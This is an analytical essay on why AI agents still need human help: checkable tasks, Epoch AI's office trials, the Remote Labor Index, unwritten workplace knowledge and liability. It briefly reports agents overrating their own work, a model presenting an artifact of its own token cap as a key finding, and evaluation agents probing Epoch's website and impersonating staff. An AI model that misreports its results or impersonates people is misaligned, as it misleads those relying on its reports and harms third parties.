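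Later economists have disputed how closely the spread of computers resembles that of electricity. Jack Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, objected that the price of computing power had fallen far faster than the price of electricity had, so the two technologies may not have spread in the same way. Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou (2014), in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compared the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They found no general boost to productivity from the spread of electricity in manufacturing, so the American surge of the 1920s may not reflect a general pattern.

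Robots also differ from electric motors in that their software can improve while the building stays the same. A motor bought in 1900 never got better at working with belts and shafts. A factory owner who waits for better robot software may therefore need less reconstruction than planned, though software can't fix a corridor that is too narrow. This difference makes David's history a weaker forecast for robots.

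### When rebuilding pays

Amazon could justify its marked floors because it owned the warehouse, bought the robots and kept the savings. Its robots also repeated the same movement millions of times, so the cost per movement was very low. And it could fence off the floor to keep most people out. A shop could use the same floor stickers and robots, but it couldn't put up the fence because its customers have to reach the shelves.

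A fairly simple machine can run without a driver on a closed route. The metro in Lille, in northern France, began carrying passengers without drivers in 1983, with doors along the platforms to keep people off the track. Its trains can go only where the city built track, but driverless rides on streets where anyone can step off the kerb, such as Waymo's, took several more decades of work on sensors and software.

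On public streets, a city that equips its junctions with transmitters pays before it knows how many cars will use the signals, and some of the savings go to car companies. Similarly, a website owner who builds an interface for someone else's agents does the work while others get much of the benefit. The city's equipment also ages. A transmitter installed this year may have to serve cars for fifteen years, while Waymo can change the behaviour of its whole fleet with a software update.

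A machine that adapts can also start work before everyone else has agreed to change. Waymo needs the state's permission to operate in San Francisco, but it doesn't need every landlord, shop and road crew there to adopt the same standard. The company pays to develop the software and can reuse most of it in the next city. This is why adaptable machines tend to suit shared places better, even when each street would be easier to drive on if it were rebuilt for robots.

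Cities and building owners do alter public places when the changes also help people. They have added kerb ramps, lifts and powered doors for wheelchair users, often because the law required it. A wheeled delivery robot can use all three, and its owner didn't have to pay for them.

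## What still limits agents where the environment already suits them?

Some workplaces already suit agents. A programmer works with text files, typed commands and error messages, all of which a language model can read and write directly. If interfaces designed for people were the main limit on agents, agents should need little human help with programming.

Agents have advanced fastest in programming and computer-checked mathematics. The June edition of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an agent that worked for 19 days without human intervention on one of the largest tasks in MirrorCode, a set of programming problems. The run cost $2,600. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 56 per cent of MirrorCode's tasks. But people still direct most of the code-writing that agents do at one leading laboratory, and agents still fall short in office work that they receive as text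 and files.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. When a step fails, Lean returns an error message and shows what remains to be proved. An agent can immediately try another step, as many times as it needs to, without a person checking its work.

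In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). By November, a newer model had redone the job in 30 hours, according to Linford's *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (2026). Lean, the software that checks the proof, is unlikely to have changed much in between, so the ninefold gain in speed probably came from the model, the harness or extra computing power, unless the agents could reuse the earlier proof.

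A person still has to check that the theorem written in Lean is the one mathematicians meant. For Fermat's theorem, that means reading about one line. Nobody can write an equivalent line for a request like "make this report clearer", so an agent that edits a report gets no error message when it fails.

### Three explanations that are hard to separate

Agents may do well at programming and formal proofs because the work is text, because a program can check the results, or because models have learned from so many examples. These advantages tend to occur together, and each makes the others easier to achieve. People can copy text easily, which is partly why AI developers had so much code to train on. Programmers can also test code by running it.

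Developers can also use a checker to produce training examples. They have a model attempt thousands of problems, mark the attempts with the checker, and train the model to produce more attempts like the successful ones. This may explain why agents do well in Lean even though people have written far less Lean than ordinary code.

Work that has some of these advantages but not others can help separate the explanations. The original OSWorld tasks happen mostly on a screen, but scripts mark them automatically. Agents' scores on them rose from 12 to about 92 per cent in two and a half years. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe similar progress in the card game Slay the Spire, which an agent plays by clicking on the screen. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90 per cent of games at the basic difficulty.

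| Work | Mostly text? | Automatic check? | What leading agents have reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Yes | Often, by running tests | Runs of several days without help |
| Proofs in Lean | Yes | Yes | Fermat's Last Theorem |
| Original OSWorld tasks | No | Yes, by script | About 92 per cent |
| Slay the Spire | No | Yes, by winning or losing | 98 per cent at the basic difficulty |
| Designing research experiments | Yes | No | Below Epoch AI's standard for its staff |

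In these five cases, automatic checking looks more important than text. The evidence is weak because there are so few cases and developers may have trained agents more on tasks they could check automatically.

Training also causes differences between models that work in the same environment. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares models on indexes that combine many tests. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Both fields consist largely of text, so a text environment can't explain why each model leads in a different one.

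Slay the Spire also lets us compare results when only the difficulty changes and the screen stays the same. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98 per cent of games at the basic difficulty but 17 per cent at the hardest. The best model at the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol, won 20 per cent, while top human players win an estimated 85 per cent. An agent that wins nearly every easy game can evidently use the interface, so most of the drop must come from how it plays. Some could still come from misread cards or stray clicks, because small mistakes are more likely to lose the game at the hardest difficulty.

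### People still steer most of the code

Agents at Google still need human help with programming. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI's share of new code rose from 25 per cent in October 2024 to 50 per cent in autumn 2025 and then 75 per cent. Human developers review the generated code. Agents and developers working together finished one complex job, moving code from one system to another, six times faster than a year earlier.

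But in October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, yet about 88 per cent of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

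Faster coding may speed up a project less than expected, because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose a change takes ten hours, with six spent writing the code and four spent choosing, reviewing and correcting the change. If agents write the code six times faster, the change still takes five hours, and even instant coding would only reduce that to four.

The 88 per cent figure doesn't show how many of those changes would have failed without a person. "Steering" could mean correcting an agent's mistake or deciding which feature to build, and a company may want its staff to make that decision however good the agent is. Only the corrections are clear evidence of a weakness in the agent. The agents were working with code, so a poorly designed screen is unlikely to explain either kind of steering.

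DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more positive a month later. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both statements may be true, since AI can contribute a great deal while people still direct most of the work. If DeepMind's index starts to rise faster, the October finding will be out of date.

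### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

Programming has unusually clear goals. Epoch AI tested agents on its own office work, which is more varied. Mantell and Stewart report that six models attempted 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt per task and no human help.

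In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best-performing models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the standards Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong and colleagues would still have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement, and many of the standards they met may have been the easier ones. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

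GPT-6 Astra misinterpreted the results of a small experiment it ran on other AI models. It set a token budget, a cap on how much text each model could produce. A model that reasons at length can use up a low budget before it reaches an answer, and 22 per cent of the runs ended without one. Astra reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, but the budget it had set caused them.

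No awkward interface prevented Astra from reading the blank answers, raising the cap and running the experiment again. An ordinary software test might well have missed the error too, because a program can run correctly while the experiment measures the wrong thing. Outside a trial, the mistake would also do harm, because someone who read only the finished report could easily believe it.

Fable 5.1's main failure was visual. Hong and colleagues gave it many examples of Epoch's graphics and asked for a new one. The model crammed in so much information that the result was hard to read, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. The design program could have contributed, but choosing what to leave out is mostly a matter of judgement.

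The 65 per cent average does not measure how much of Epoch's work agents can do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If they keep removing tasks that agents have mastered, the average could stay low even as agents take over more of the work.

Newer models also fell short. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two and four others. None met the standard for employees, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capability (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). This verdict can hide partial progress, however, as binary completion can on OSWorld 2.0.

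Interfaces played some part in the failures in an earlier trial. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher gave agents his own regular tasks, and they failed all of them. One task was to move an article to the publishing site Substack, which depends partly on being able to operate a website. The later failures in planning an experiment and interpreting its results had much less to do with the interface.

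### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, built it from 240 projects that freelancers had completed through the hiring site Upwork. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a median completion time of 11.5 hours and a median price of $200. The agent receives the written brief and the files it needs. Human experts then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and accept it only if it satisfies the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would take it.

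The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index launched in 2025. In the latest results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026), GPT-5.5 met it on 6.3 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5 on 15.8 per cent. The leaderboard has no results for GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2, which might well do better.

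Better models explain only part of this rise. The newer agents could work for up to 24 hours and spend $50 per project ($150 for Fable 5), while the earlier agents could spend $30. A separate "critic" agent also inspected each piece of work and sent it back for changes, because the working agents tended to overrate their own results.

Scale Labs sorted the failures of the 2025 agents into four groups. Some projects failed in more than one way, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

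| Failure | Share of failed projects | Could a human interface be the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurish quality | 45.6% | Possibly, if the agent can't use the design software well |
| Missing or unfinished parts | 35.7% | Possibly, but the agent may also have stopped too early |
| Corrupt, empty or wrong files | 17.6% | Possibly, through faulty exports |
| Inconsistent parts, such as a house that changes between views | 14.8% | Less likely |

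These groups describe the finished work, so they can't show what caused each failure. The agents received text and files, but many had to use software made for people to produce films or design buildings and jewellery. The Center for AI Safety thinks agents are still weakest at operating professional applications. That view supports the case against interfaces more strongly than anything in Epoch's trials does, although an agent that used the software perfectly could still produce a poor design.

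Longer jobs were not consistently harder for agents. In OSWorld 2.0, agents did worse on longer tasks, but on the Remote Labor Index their success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the human working time increased. Agents still failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game, but finished in minutes some coding and digital art jobs that would take a person hours. A long series of clicks therefore can't be the main explanation for these failures.

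### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Someone who blames the environment could reply that even a folder of text files is designed for people. An accounts clerk knows which manager always wants a second quote and which supplier sends invoices twice. Colleagues could ask one another about these things, so nobody wrote them down. An agent that sees only the files lacks some of the knowledge the clerk uses.

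This reply widens the original claim considerably, because clearer buttons or an API would not provide the missing knowledge. People would have to record their customs or answer the agent's questions. The reply also risks making the claim impossible to test, since after almost any failure one can think of an instruction that would have prevented it. Astra would have avoided its mistake if its instructions had warned that a low token budget produces blank answers, but we expect a competent researcher to know that or find it out.

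A fair test would give the same written material to an agent and to a skilled person who is new to the organisation. If both fail because they lack the same fact, the missing fact is the likely cause. If the newcomer succeeds and the agent fails, the agent's limits are the better explanation. Researchers could then have experienced staff write down their customs and see how much the agent improves. The staff would have to do this before seeing the agent's mistakes, or they might write the answers into their notes. The study of 440 desktop tasks had a similar problem, because its repaired command library fitted the checks that decided the score.

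The Remote Labor Index comes fairly close to the first half of this test. It excludes work that needs direct contact with a client, and a freelancer had already completed each project. Even so, Fable 5 fell short on about 84 per cent of them. The comparison is imperfect because the freelancers may have learned things from their clients that weren't in the brief. They also had years of training, but that is more a matter of the worker's skill than of the client's workplace.

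Epoch's chart supports the same conclusion, since Fable 5.1 could see the house style in the examples but did not follow it. Agents in OSWorld 2.0 also dropped requirements that were written in their instructions.

In other cases, it is unclear whether the agent or the user is at fault. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 for a fun and engaging version of a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes the first version as accurate but joyless, with fifteen weeks of material and tests. When he asked for something beautiful, the model made a childish game in which the user rang bells. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. He was unsure whether to blame a difference in taste, his own instructions or a weakness in the model.

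A human designer might also have got the first version wrong, but would probably learn Mollick's preferences from his reaction and remember them for the next project. Agents seem to be worse at this. The July edition of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduces EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models improve with experience, and concludes that they struggle to. If that also holds in offices, an agent will lack knowledge for longer than a new employee, who starts with the same gaps but fills them over the first few months.

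Organisations can help agents learn unwritten customs by keeping records of past decisions and letting agents ask questions. Epoch's trial allowed no help, so agents could not learn these customs by asking, as new employees usually do. A version that let agents ask a colleague five questions would show how many of their failures came from missing information rather than poor judgement.

### Who answers for a mistake?

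An agent can't pay compensation or lose a professional licence, so a person or company has to answer for its errors. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an early case about a chatbot, the airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

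A company that expects to be held responsible for an agent's work has good reason to have a person approve it. Suppose a five-minute check costs $5 in wages and catches every error. If an undetected error in a chart would cost $200, checking saves money when more than 2.5 per cent of charts are wrong. If an error in a payment would cost $50,000, checking saves money when more than one payment in 10,000 is wrong. Agents may therefore become reliable enough to make charts unsupervised long before companies let them send large payments alone.

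Approval can also take more than five minutes. On one architecture project in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator. Its 3D model was malformed, but a reviewer had to open the model to discover this. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge instead of people. The judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the share that human experts accepted, so a firm that relied on it would have sent clients a lot of bad work.

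Mollick stopped one agent out of caution. He asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. The agent considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments, began to schedule its own tasks, and asked if it could send public records requests. Mollick told it to make only a demonstration because he worried that it would take customers' money without providing something of quality.

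No website or program was in the agent's way, and he could have let it continue. But he stopped it because he doubted its work, so he might have let a more reliable agent go on. Responsibility and ability are hard to separate in such cases.

Agents may also harm people who never agreed to use one. Epoch AI lists three events in October 2026, involving the company Trajectory Labs, in which agents probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff. The agents were part of an outside evaluation of AI behaviour and accessed no private data. An approval step protects a website's owner only if the agent's user checks for this kind of harm, so some owners have a further reason to ban agents.

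Plenty of evidence shows that companies require approval. Google's developers review generated code, and OpenAI normally gives users of Codex and ChatGPT Work extra protections, including automatic review and a confirmation policy. OpenAI left these out when comparing GPT-6 Astra's safety with that of other models, to keep the comparison fair. Tests run this way may overstate how quickly an agent finishes work in a real office.

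There is much less evidence about how much requiring approval slows the use of agents. None of these examples measures the delay, or how many jobs people keep from agents because no one wants to be responsible for the result. Epoch's charts suggest that supervision can loosen as reliability improves. It may loosen more slowly where the law requires a particular person's signature, as it often does for an engineer's drawings. A firm could measure the effect by letting an agent do a random half of its low-risk jobs without approval, then comparing the time taken and the cost of errors between the two halves.
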